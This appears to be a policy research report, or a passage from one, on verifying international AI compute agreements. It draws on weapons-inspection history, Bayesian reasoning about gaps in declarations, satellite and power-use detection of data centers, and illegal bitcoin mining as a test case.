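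Physical evidence contradicted North Korea's declaration. When inspections began in May 1992, North Korea presented less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single run in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. If both came from one run, their compositions should have matched each other and fitted the history of the reactor fuel, but they did neither. An inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, said there were "two gloves and they don't fit". North Korea had also let inspectors wipe surfaces for traces, apparently without realising how much a laboratory could learn from them.

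The samples showed that North Korea's account was false, but not how much plutonium was missing from it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) could say only that there might be more, "grams or kilograms". The inspectors asked to visit two sites they believed held nuclear waste. Satellite images showed that someone had covered a waste area with earth and planted trees on it. North Korea refused the visits, saying the sites were military, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance because the refusal of access left the agency unable to verify that no plutonium had been diverted. The board did not claim that any had been.

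A contradiction between records is stronger evidence than a missing document. Suppose a country says it shredded a chip in January, but the supplier's log shows the chip arriving for repair in March. One such case could be a clerk's typing error. If it happened with 500 chips, innocent explanations would become less likely, though investigators still wouldn't know where the chips were.

### Iraq: weapons destroyed without witnesses

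The 1991 ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In March 1992 it admitted that it had held some back, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports that Iraq had kept two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons out of its declarations. According to a 1999 UN report, inspectors had to revise earlier favourable findings, which had generally accepted Iraq's declarations at face value.

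Iraq's secret destruction of munitions made it very hard to account for them all. In a balance of 127,941 munitions, 550 filled ones were still unaccounted for, according to a document hosted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Inspectors also couldn't account for 15,900 empty ones that Iraq said it had melted, because weighing melted steel doesn't show how many shells went into it.

In February 2003 Blix, by then head of a new inspection body, told the Security Council in remarks published by the UN that an Iraqi document suggested some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He added that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he didn't rule it out. The American and British governments treated the unexplained gaps as evidence of hidden weapons, and their forces invaded the next month. In June Blix reported that his inspectors had found no evidence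 of continued or resumed weapons programmes (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found only small numbers of old chemical munitions. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

Iraq had lied about its weapons but no longer had them. A company that bought smuggled chips and later shredded them in a panic would be in a similar position. The discrepancy would be real because its records were false, but a search would find no chips.

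### Syria: gaps that stayed open

Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) arranged to have destroyed. The OPCW's inspectors then spent a decade asking about gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly, but 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors raised were still open when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

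By then there was plenty of other evidence against the declaration. Inspectors had found traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and OPCW investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017, years after the declared stock was gone. The new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites and collect documents, and promised to destroy whatever remained. By the spring of 2025 the OPCW had a list of more than 100 suspected sites, while Assad's government had declared fewer than 30. Some of the suspected sites may prove irrelevant, but the inspectors' long refusal to close the case looks justified.

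All four states had left something important out of their first declarations, but this doesn't mean that most parties with a gap are hiding something. Inspectors looked so hard at these states partly because other governments already suspected them.

### How far a gap should change the estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how much an unexplained gap should raise the probability of concealment. The inputs here are invented. Suppose that 10% of declaring parties conceal chips, and that an unexplained gap appears in 80% of the concealing cases and 40% of the honest ones. Then

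$$P(\text{concealing} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.08}{0.44} \approx 18\%$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 parties, 100 are concealing chips, and 80 of those have an unexplained gap. Of the 900 honest parties, 360 also have one. An inspector who accused all 440 parties with gaps would be wrong about 360 of them.

Better records help because they reduce the number of honest parties with gaps:

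| Honest parties with a gap | Concealing parties with a gap | Chance of concealment if there is a gap | Chance of concealment if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

In the last row, the manufacturers' records have also improved, so fewer parties that hide chips can avoid a gap. Better records matter most when a party's books balance, because a party that bought its hidden chips outside the recorded supply chain would have no gap to explain, and inspectors could easily give it a clean report.

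The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the records. If half of all parties were concealing chips, the same gap would raise the probability of concealment to 67%. Two governments that start with different levels of trust in a country can therefore disagree in good faith about the same balance sheet, as American agencies did over South Africa.

More evidence can change the estimate substantially. Suppose inspectors ask to visit the building where the missing chips were last recorded. If 60% of concealing parties with a gap would refuse, but only 5% of honest ones, a refusal raises the probability of concealment from 18% to about 73%. If commercial secrecy would lead 30% of the honest parties to refuse, a refusal raises it only to 31%. Agreeing on the terms of such visits before the handover would therefore help, by leaving an honest party little reason to refuse.

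### When is a gap large enough to matter?

Even a gap that points to concealment may be too small to be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Four set no limit because they focus on how to check compliance. The four that do are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

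Some of these limits apply to a cluster's speed and others to the total operations in a training run. The table converts speeds into H100e. The last column assumes 8,000 H100s running together at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second each.

| Proposal | Oversight of clusters starts at | Largest cluster allowed | Largest training run allowed, in operations | Time for 8,000 H100s to reach that total |
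|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | No separate limit | $10^{24}$ | 4 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not set | Not set | $10^{25}$ | 5 weeks |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 50 H100e | About 5,050 H100e | $10^{27}$ | 10 years |
| Aguirre | About 500 H100e | About 50,500 H100e | $10^{27}$ | 10 years |

The 8,000 missing chips are 500 times the lowest threshold in the table and less than a sixth of the highest. They exceed Miotti and colleagues' limit on cluster size if chip speed is measured at 8-bit precision. An H100 is half as fast at 16 bits, so the limit would then allow about 10,100 of them. The gap also doesn't show whether the chips are together. If they were split into 500 separate groups of 16, they wouldn't break Scher and colleagues' cap.

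The IAEA could set a threshold of 8 kg for plutonium because physics largely determines how much a bomb needs. Compute has no such fixed amount, because a party with half as many chips can run them for twice as long. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to keep reducing the compute that a dangerous capability requires, so a threshold that was safe when the parties signed could be too high three years later. The proposals also disagree about which AI systems are dangerous, which is why their limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand.

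Nobody has the authority to set a threshold, either. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates hardware inventory reports as low-feasibility for now because they would require a central verification body, which doesn't exist. Until one does, the parties to each handover will have to write their own threshold into the agreement. They should do this before the count, because afterwards each side would know which threshold favored it.

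### Records, visits or a presumption of hidden stock

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors detect a violation. An unexplained discrepancy makes the choice harder, because there may be no violation. The receiving party can ask for more records, make more visits, or treat the missing chips as a working hidden cluster.

Let $p$ be the probability that the chips are hidden, $F$ the cost of treating an honest party as a cheat, and $M$ the cost of leaving a real hidden stock alone. Treating the gap as hidden stock makes sense when

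$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F$$

If, for simplicity, we use the 18% from the Bayesian example as $p$, then $M$ has to be more than 4.5 times $F$. At 47%, $M$ only has to be slightly larger than $F$.

Asking for records is so little trouble that almost any gap justifies it. The drawback is delay. South Africa's accounts took years to settle, while in four days 8,000 H100s could complete a training run that Scher and colleagues would ban. Site visits are quicker if the receiving party knows where to go, and they can reveal contradictions like the one inspectors found in North Korea. But they disrupt work and expose commercial secrets, and if the chips really were shredded, inspectors could search warehouses for years without finding them.

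Measures that treat the gap as hidden stock range from idling some declared chips to sanctions or force. The country in the worked example could leave 8,000 of its declared chips switched off until it explained the missing ones. That would idle less than 1% of its fleet and give it a good reason to search its storerooms, though it wouldn't stop anyone from using a hidden cluster. Iraq shows how much harm sanctions or force can do when the suspicion is wrong. Pressure can also end inspections, as when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty while the IAEA was still asking for access.

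Too much patience is also risky. If a party faces no consequences for an unexplained gap, the next one has less reason to keep good records and can more easily use bad records to hide chips. The US government took a middle course when it blacklisted Megaspeed on the risk of diversion alone. Such a measure is easier to defend if the government can lift it once the chips are found.

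## Can satellites find an undeclared cluster?

Satellite images are an obvious place to start looking for missing chips, because anyone can buy the images without the country's permission. Large clusters are much easier to spot than small ones. The 8,000 missing chips in the worked example would draw about 10 megawatts if they were H100s running together, which is near the limit of what satellites can detect.

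### What a data center looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group catalogs large AI data centers, relies on the equipment outside the hall that holds the chips. The hall itself is a poor clue because it is a large building with a flat, pale roof, much like a warehouse. The cooling equipment is so bulky that it usually stands beside the hall or on its roof. Air-cooled chillers, which work like giant refrigerators, are rectangular boxes with many small fans on top. Cooling towers, which lose heat by evaporating water, have fewer and much larger fans. Backup generators are long boxes lined up along the building. A substation brings in power from the grid, and in the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with metal boxes and cables.

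Hospitals also have generators and factories also have substations, so Epoch AI looks for all three features together. But some of them may not be visible at a data centre. Chinese substations are often inside a building, with only the cables showing. Amazon's standard hall has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, adds that water-cooled chillers are usually indoors and that a substation next to a hall may serve a neighbour.

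A data centre is easier to recognise during construction than once it is finished. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof, and then install the cooling and power equipment. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. The European Sentinel-2 satellites publish free images with ten-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Inspectors who suspect a finished building can search the archives for earlier images, and those taken before the roof went on may show where the rows of racks would stand. They would find less if the owner had moved into an existing building, as xAI did when it put Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory in Memphis.

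### From fans to chips

Abilene shows how Epoch AI gets from a picture to a number of chips. High-resolution images show rows of chillers there, each with 24 fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a chiller with a given number of fans can remove. It then estimates the IT power, which is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw:

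$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling units} \times \text{capacity per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. If a building had 100 chillers that could each remove 1.2 megawatts of heat, and the overhead were 1.2, its computers could draw 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the actual figure at 103 megawatts for each of the site's eight buildings.

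The next step depends on the model of chip. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering GB200s in June 2025. Nvidia rates each one at up to 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment:

$$\frac{103{,}000{,}000}{1{,}200 \times 1.74} \approx 49{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

At about 2.5 H100e each, that comes to roughly 125,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 127,000 for the first building. Epoch AI puts the whole site at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.02 million H100e.

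Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the chillers were the only evidence for one Abilene building, the range would be 74 to 144 megawatts, or about 35,000 to 69,000 GB200s. The cooling model has done better in tests. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere they were 77% to 118% of a reference value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the reference data, and some reference values were estimates.

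The model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity at Google's data center in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, which have two 5.5-metre fans each. That is almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 megawatts of IT power per building, so even a correct estimate of cooling capacity would not have directly given the IT load. Misidentifying equipment can cause worse errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

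The type of chip can affect an estimate of a site's computing capacity more than the fans do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power but only 81,000 H100e, or about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with more than 1,200 at Abilene. An inspector who knew a hidden site's power but guessed the wrong chips could misjudge its capacity by a factor of 2.6.

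Abilene is also an unusually easy case. Epoch AI had six sources for its total power, including cooling, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. An Oracle executive later said that six buildings represented 618 megawatts, which matches 103 megawatts of IT power per building. An undeclared site would have no earnings call, and probably no accurate permit, to narrow the range.

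### Telling whether anything is running

A finished building may still be empty. In March 2026 Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two. A month later Oracle said that only 200 megawatts was operational. Epoch AI had estimated that the site held about 510,000 H100e in March. It now estimates 255,000 for that month and doesn't reach 509,000 until late May. A quarter of its current total of 1.02 million H100e comes from two buildings that nobody has publicly confirmed are running. The latest high-resolution image dates from July, so Epoch AI assumed that these buildings would take as long to finish as an earlier one had.

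Ordinary satellite images can also show whether cooling fans are turning. A satellite can record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade leaves a coloured fringe. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites these fringes as strong evidence that two buildings at a Meta site were working.

Thermal cameras measure heat directly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in March 2026 SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, launched HotSat-2, a satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. A 5.5-metre fan would cover less than two pixels at that resolution, so an analyst might see which bank of cooling equipment was warm but couldn't count the fans. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking a building's temperature through the day, which takes several images, because chips that run constantly should keep the temperature within a narrow range.

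Most of the claims about how well thermal imaging works come from companies that sell it. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed activity inside. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* offers investors a way to learn when a data center starts up. The company also says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day (DataCentreNews UK). The Federation still lists thermal images of working data centers as a subject for future research. Heat from bitcoin machines like those at Rockdale is no different from heat from AI chips, so heat alone can't show which of the two a site is running.

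SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* gives a more specific example, though SynMax is a vendor too and used a drone for the thermal review. In March 2026, SynMax judged that a 50-megawatt unit at the Vineland data center campus was not operating, although its cooling was installed and its reported start date was October 2025. A receiving party could use the same check on a hall that the declaring party describes as idle. Like power accounting, the check would not detect chips stored in crates.

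### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation compared images with company claims at two sites. In October 2024 the developer Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported the claim, showing disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but the company also postponed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

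In Memphis, the local utility had disclosed that a substation at Colossus 1 would supply about 150 megawatts. The Federation's analyst saw another substation of similar size in an October 2025 image and inferred that it would supply about as much, which agreed with the utility's plans. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The range includes the published figure, but it would also fit a 500-megawatt site whose owner declared only 300.

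The gas turbines in Memphis are the closest parallel to an incomplete declaration. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extras, and the October image showed 12. A plane passenger took the April photographs, though the Federation thinks satellite images would also have been good enough to count the turbines.

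In both places the analyst knew where to look. The Federation doubts that anyone could reliably identify even hyperscale sites (by its definition, at least 50 to 100 megawatts) without knowing their locations, because the buildings may be too generic. The one automated test in the literature had more encouraging results.

### Why small clusters disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks, using H100-like chips that need about one kilowatt each.

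| Size | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Large chiller plants or arrays of cooling towers | 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets; 3% of buildings have central chillers |
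| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings have packaged units like these |

The largest of these clusters would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of big cooling towers would look odd. The smallest fits in a 12-metre container. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, nearly all of them below 18,500 square metres. The 3% of these smaller buildings with cooling towers come to around 175,000. Most of those towers are probably small rooftop models, so an analyst would have to judge the size and arrangement of the equipment as well as its presence.

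The automated test is a data center classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten use this result to support their 10-megawatt limit, but they report neither the number of sites in the sample nor the false-alarm rate. If the sample had only 20 large sites, the classifier could still miss up to 14% of such sites in general (at 95% confidence), compared with 3% if it had 100.

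The four misses also don't establish an exact limit. They were the only sites below 10 megawatts, and the classifier had no examples between 3.2 and 10. The method's real cut-off could be anywhere in that gap, or the classifier might miss some sites just above it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Because cooling depends on power, the limit on what satellites can detect is measured in megawatts, while the proposed treaties set their limits in computing capacity. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Omaha held 40,000 H100e in 2024, and it projects that a fifth building with the same 79 megawatts will hold about 400,000 in 2028. At those rates, if satellites missed a 10-megawatt hall, they would have missed about 5,000 H100e in 2024 and would miss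 about 50,000 in 2028.

### Searching a whole country

Most published work confirms sites that somebody has already listed. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) began with addresses from commercial records and used high-resolution aerial and satellite images to check that each point fell on a plausible building. Even with an address, the point could land on the wrong building on a campus, or the image could be older than the data center.

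Epoch AI sometimes searches a wider area. After a newspaper mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. An analyst can therefore find an unlisted data center, at least when a tip narrows the area to a county and the company hasn't tried to hide it.

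A national search has to cope with many more ordinary buildings. Suppose five of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings contained undeclared clusters, all large enough for a classifier to recognise. Since nobody has published a false-alarm rate for Clymer's, the table tries several:

| False-alarm rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Chance that a flagged building hides a cluster |
|---|---|---|
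| 1% | 59,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 5,900 | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 590 | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 59 | 8% |

Even a very good classifier that wrongly flagged only one building in 10,000 would leave inspectors with almost 600 addresses to check. Visiting them all would take about 30 years at the 20 challenge inspections a year in Scher and colleagues' draft, so analysts would first have to examine the images more closely. If they could dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep all five real sites, about 35 buildings would remain, which inspectors could visit in less than two years. The 30 or so remaining false alarms would be the most convincing ones, perhaps hospitals with their own chillers, generators and substation, and another satellite image might not be enough to rule them out.

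Even a perfect classifier would find mostly innocent data centers. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts, about 400 between 10 and 100 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The numbers must be higher now. They were probably higher then too, since *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023 for China alone, although the size categories differ. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Inspectors could cross off the declared sites, but they would still have to visit or otherwise clear ordinary data centers, such as those that store bank records or stream films.

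Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for a large state. The Federation puts the price of commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million, not counting analysis. The sharpest images cost more, and clouds would force some repeats. Searchers could save money by using free Sentinel-2 images to find new construction, then buying close-ups of only those places.

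The accounts can suggest how big a site to look for and narrow down when it appeared. If 8,000 chips left a distributor in March 2025, analysts could look for buildings that gained about 10 megawatts of cooling in the following year. The owner could defeat this search by dividing the chips among several buildings. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images, including infrared ones, to help most when inspectors can also visit the suspect sites.

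### How much the public catalogs have found

By September 2026, Epoch AI's catalog covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI put the share at 46% on December 3, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, and now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten give an outdated figure of 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100 equivalents.

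Public researchers have about tripled their coverage in a year, but the 46% doesn't measure how well satellites can search, because Epoch AI usually learned of a site from news, company statements or other databases and then used images to measure it. Much of the remaining compute is probably in places nobody has tried to conceal. The catalog focuses on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI says data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

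Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. Horinger, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, holds less than 5% of the 1.77 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures imply for China at the end of 2025. Its chip count depends on assumptions about which Huawei chips it contains. For most of China's compute, a receiving party that relied on the public catalog would have no building to compare with the declaration.

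## Can power use and suppliers reveal an undeclared cluster?

A hidden cluster can occupy a building that looks ordinary from above, but it still needs electricity and equipment. Utilities and equipment makers keep records of what they supply. Inspectors who can get these records could use them to look for a cluster that satellites have missed, provided it stands out among other large customers.

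### How much power the chips need

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before anyone switches on the rest of the building. Epoch AI estimates the extra power in three steps, using figures based largely on Nvidia's GB200 systems:

$$0.7\ \text{kW} \times 1.53 \times 1.14 \times 1.4 \approx 1.7\ \text{kW per chip}$$

The first two multipliers cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment, as in the Abilene estimate, and the third adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. On this estimate, 10,000 H100s would need about 17 megawatts at their peak. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 megawatts, which is closer to what the servers alone would draw. That is low for a whole site, but it is a sensible cut-off for starting a search because a lower cut-off misses fewer clusters.

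In the worked example, the 8,000 missing chips would need about 14 megawatts with cooling if they were H100s, and about 23 if they were GB200s. A newer chip usually draws more power than an older one but does much more computing with it. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. If 10,000 H100s need 10 megawatts, then chips that are $t$ years newer can supply the same capacity with

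$$P(t) = \frac{10}{1.4^{\,t}}\ \text{MW}$$

That is 5.1 megawatts after two years and 1.9 after five. Power efficiency at Google's Omaha site has improved faster. According to Epoch AI, 10,000 H100e need about 7 megawatts of IT power in the building that opened there in mid-2026, just over a third of what they needed in 2024.

The trend makes new chips easier to hide, but not smuggled H100s, which will draw as much power in 2030 as they did in 2023. If the receiving party knows which chip models are missing, it can work out what power load to look for.

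### What the utility sees

A cluster in constant use draws a lot of power, and nearly the same amount at three in the morning as at noon. Most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility with hourly meter readings could list the customers whose average load is close to their peak.

The list would include many customers with no AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the clusters with other users of steady power:

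| Cluster | Steady load | Data centers worldwide at or above this load | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Crypto mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States alone |

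The data center counts come from Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates and are probably too low. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American sites that mine cryptocurrency, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts each. A site that size could switch a small part of its power to AI chips without changing its total load.

An aluminum smelter could also hide a cluster's power use. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data center. Inspectors could also compare the electricity a smelter buys with the metal it sells. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so diverting 10 megawatts for a year would reduce a smelter's output by about 6,000 tonnes. A small smelter would struggle to explain that loss, but it would be little more than 1% of output at a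 smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year.

Old meter readings are useful too, because inspectors can compare the date when a load began with the date when chips went missing.

Experts disagree about how useful power data is for finding undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues rate it as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more, and give it no rating for smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, because they expect that a state could eventually train one model across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site. They argue that a government could afford to split training this way even if it made training 30% more expensive. But if inspectors had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of the 20 sites, they would have an 88% chance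 of noticing at least one.

### Clusters that make their own power

Utility records omit any power a site generates for itself, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a fairly straightforward way to hide a cluster of any size. On-site generators are also becoming too common to look suspicious. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI companies have turned to them, usually running on natural gas, because grid connections are scarce. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by building gas turbines.

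Generators need fuel, however. To produce 10 megawatts, diesel generators that are 40% efficient would burn about 60,000 litres a day, roughly two tanker loads. Neighbours would notice the trucks. Gas from a pipeline attracts less attention, but the gas supplier also meters what it delivers.

American operators also need air-quality permits for gas turbines and backup generators. Epoch AI has found that the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Someone building a secret cluster would presumably not apply, or would describe it as something else, but the exhaust could still reveal the site. Ostrovsky cites a University of Tennessee analysis that found nitrogen dioxide spiked in neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 in Memphis after the turbines arrived. That site draws hundreds of megawatts, and the exhaust from a 10-megawatt plant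 would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic fumes.

A military reactor would avoid both the fuel deliveries and the exhaust. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. Few countries have naval reactors, but the United States and China both do. A site that uses a large, distant power source also needs a transmission line. Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can see such lines, and that burying one would be slow and visible too.

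### Bitcoin miners as a test

The search for illegal bitcoin mines is the closest real test of these methods. Miners compete for bitcoin by solving numerical puzzles on racks of specialised machines that run day and night and turn almost all their electricity into heat.

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimates each country's share of the world's mining from location data supplied by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power. China's reported share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29% in September and was 21.11% in January 2022. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many miners had kept working after the ban and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location. They also hid from the authorities by using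 off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

The January share amounts to about 40 million trillion calculations a second. If every machine used only 30 joules per trillion calculations, which was very efficient at the time, the miners would have needed 1.2 gigawatts, enough to run and cool about 700,000 H100s. We can't tell from this what share of China's miners escaped, because the Centre's data don't separate those who moved abroad from those who shut down. Some local officials may also have ignored the ban. Even so, miners seem to have kept using more than a gigawatt for banned computing in a country whose government controls the main grid companies.

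Bitcoin mines still operate in China. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a November 2025 Reuters article reprinted by LexisNexis, reports that China's share of Bitcoin mining was 14% at the end of October, according to the tracking service Hashrate Index. It adds that miners have taken advantage of a data center boom in provinces with cheap energy.

Malaysia has searched more methodically. Mining is legal there, but many miners steal their electricity. DW reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had detected 13,827 premises where miners were stealing power, and that the thefts cost it more than $1 billion between 2020 and August 2025. According to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the utility measures the electricity it feeds into an area and subtracts what its customers' meters record. If the difference is too large, teams fly thermal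 drones over the streets at night and then search on foot with handheld sensors.

The miners use heat shields and move between empty shops and abandoned houses to avoid detection, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). Some play recordings of nature sounds to cover the noise of the machines, which has led residents to call the police about strange bird sounds.

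Bernama's *Police Bust Illegal Bitcoin Mining, Seize Equipment Worth Nearly RM1 Mln* (2026) describes raids on seven small sites with 259 machines in total. At about 3 kilowatts a machine, each site would have drawn about 110 kilowatts on average, as much as 65 H100s with cooling. So a utility that wants to help can find a load far too small for satellites to detect. But the police raided these sites because the public had reported power disruptions, which a miner with a properly installed connection might not have caused.

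Nobody knows how many bitcoin mines Malaysia has missed. In May 2026 a deputy minister still put the annual loss from stolen power at 700 million ringgit, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026). If stolen power is worth half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that loss corresponds to an average load of 160 megawatts, including mines that the police later found.

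A state-backed AI cluster would be harder to catch than Bitcoin miners who steal power. It would not need to steal, so metered use would match the power supplied, and the police and the utility would be on its side. Miners also have to send their results to the outside world, which is how Cambridge could tell they were still working. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy traffic of AI training stays inside the cluster and the owner can cut the external connection altogether.

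The miners had the advantage that their machines work independently, so they could put 37 in a shop and another 37 across town. AI chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so splitting them into thousands of small groups would slow them down badly. A hidden AI cluster would therefore probably have fewer, larger sites than the miners did.

### Following the equipment

Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to international inspectors even for clusters of 16 H100e, far below the size at which they expect power data to help. They focus mainly on sales of chips and servers, but a party that obtained its chips without leaving a record would still have to buy the other equipment a cluster needs.

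In its cost model, Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land, power and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 12 megawatts of IT power, so at that rate its owner would spend almost $150 million on top of the servers and networks. An old factory would cost less to convert, but would probably still need new cooling and electrical equipment.

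| Purchase | Rough amount for 10,000 H100s | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | 12 units of 1.2 MW each | Hospitals, factories, large offices |
| Transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects circuits) | Enough for 17 MW | Factories, housing developments |
| Optical transceivers, which connect servers by fibre | Tens of thousands | Telecom companies, other data centers |
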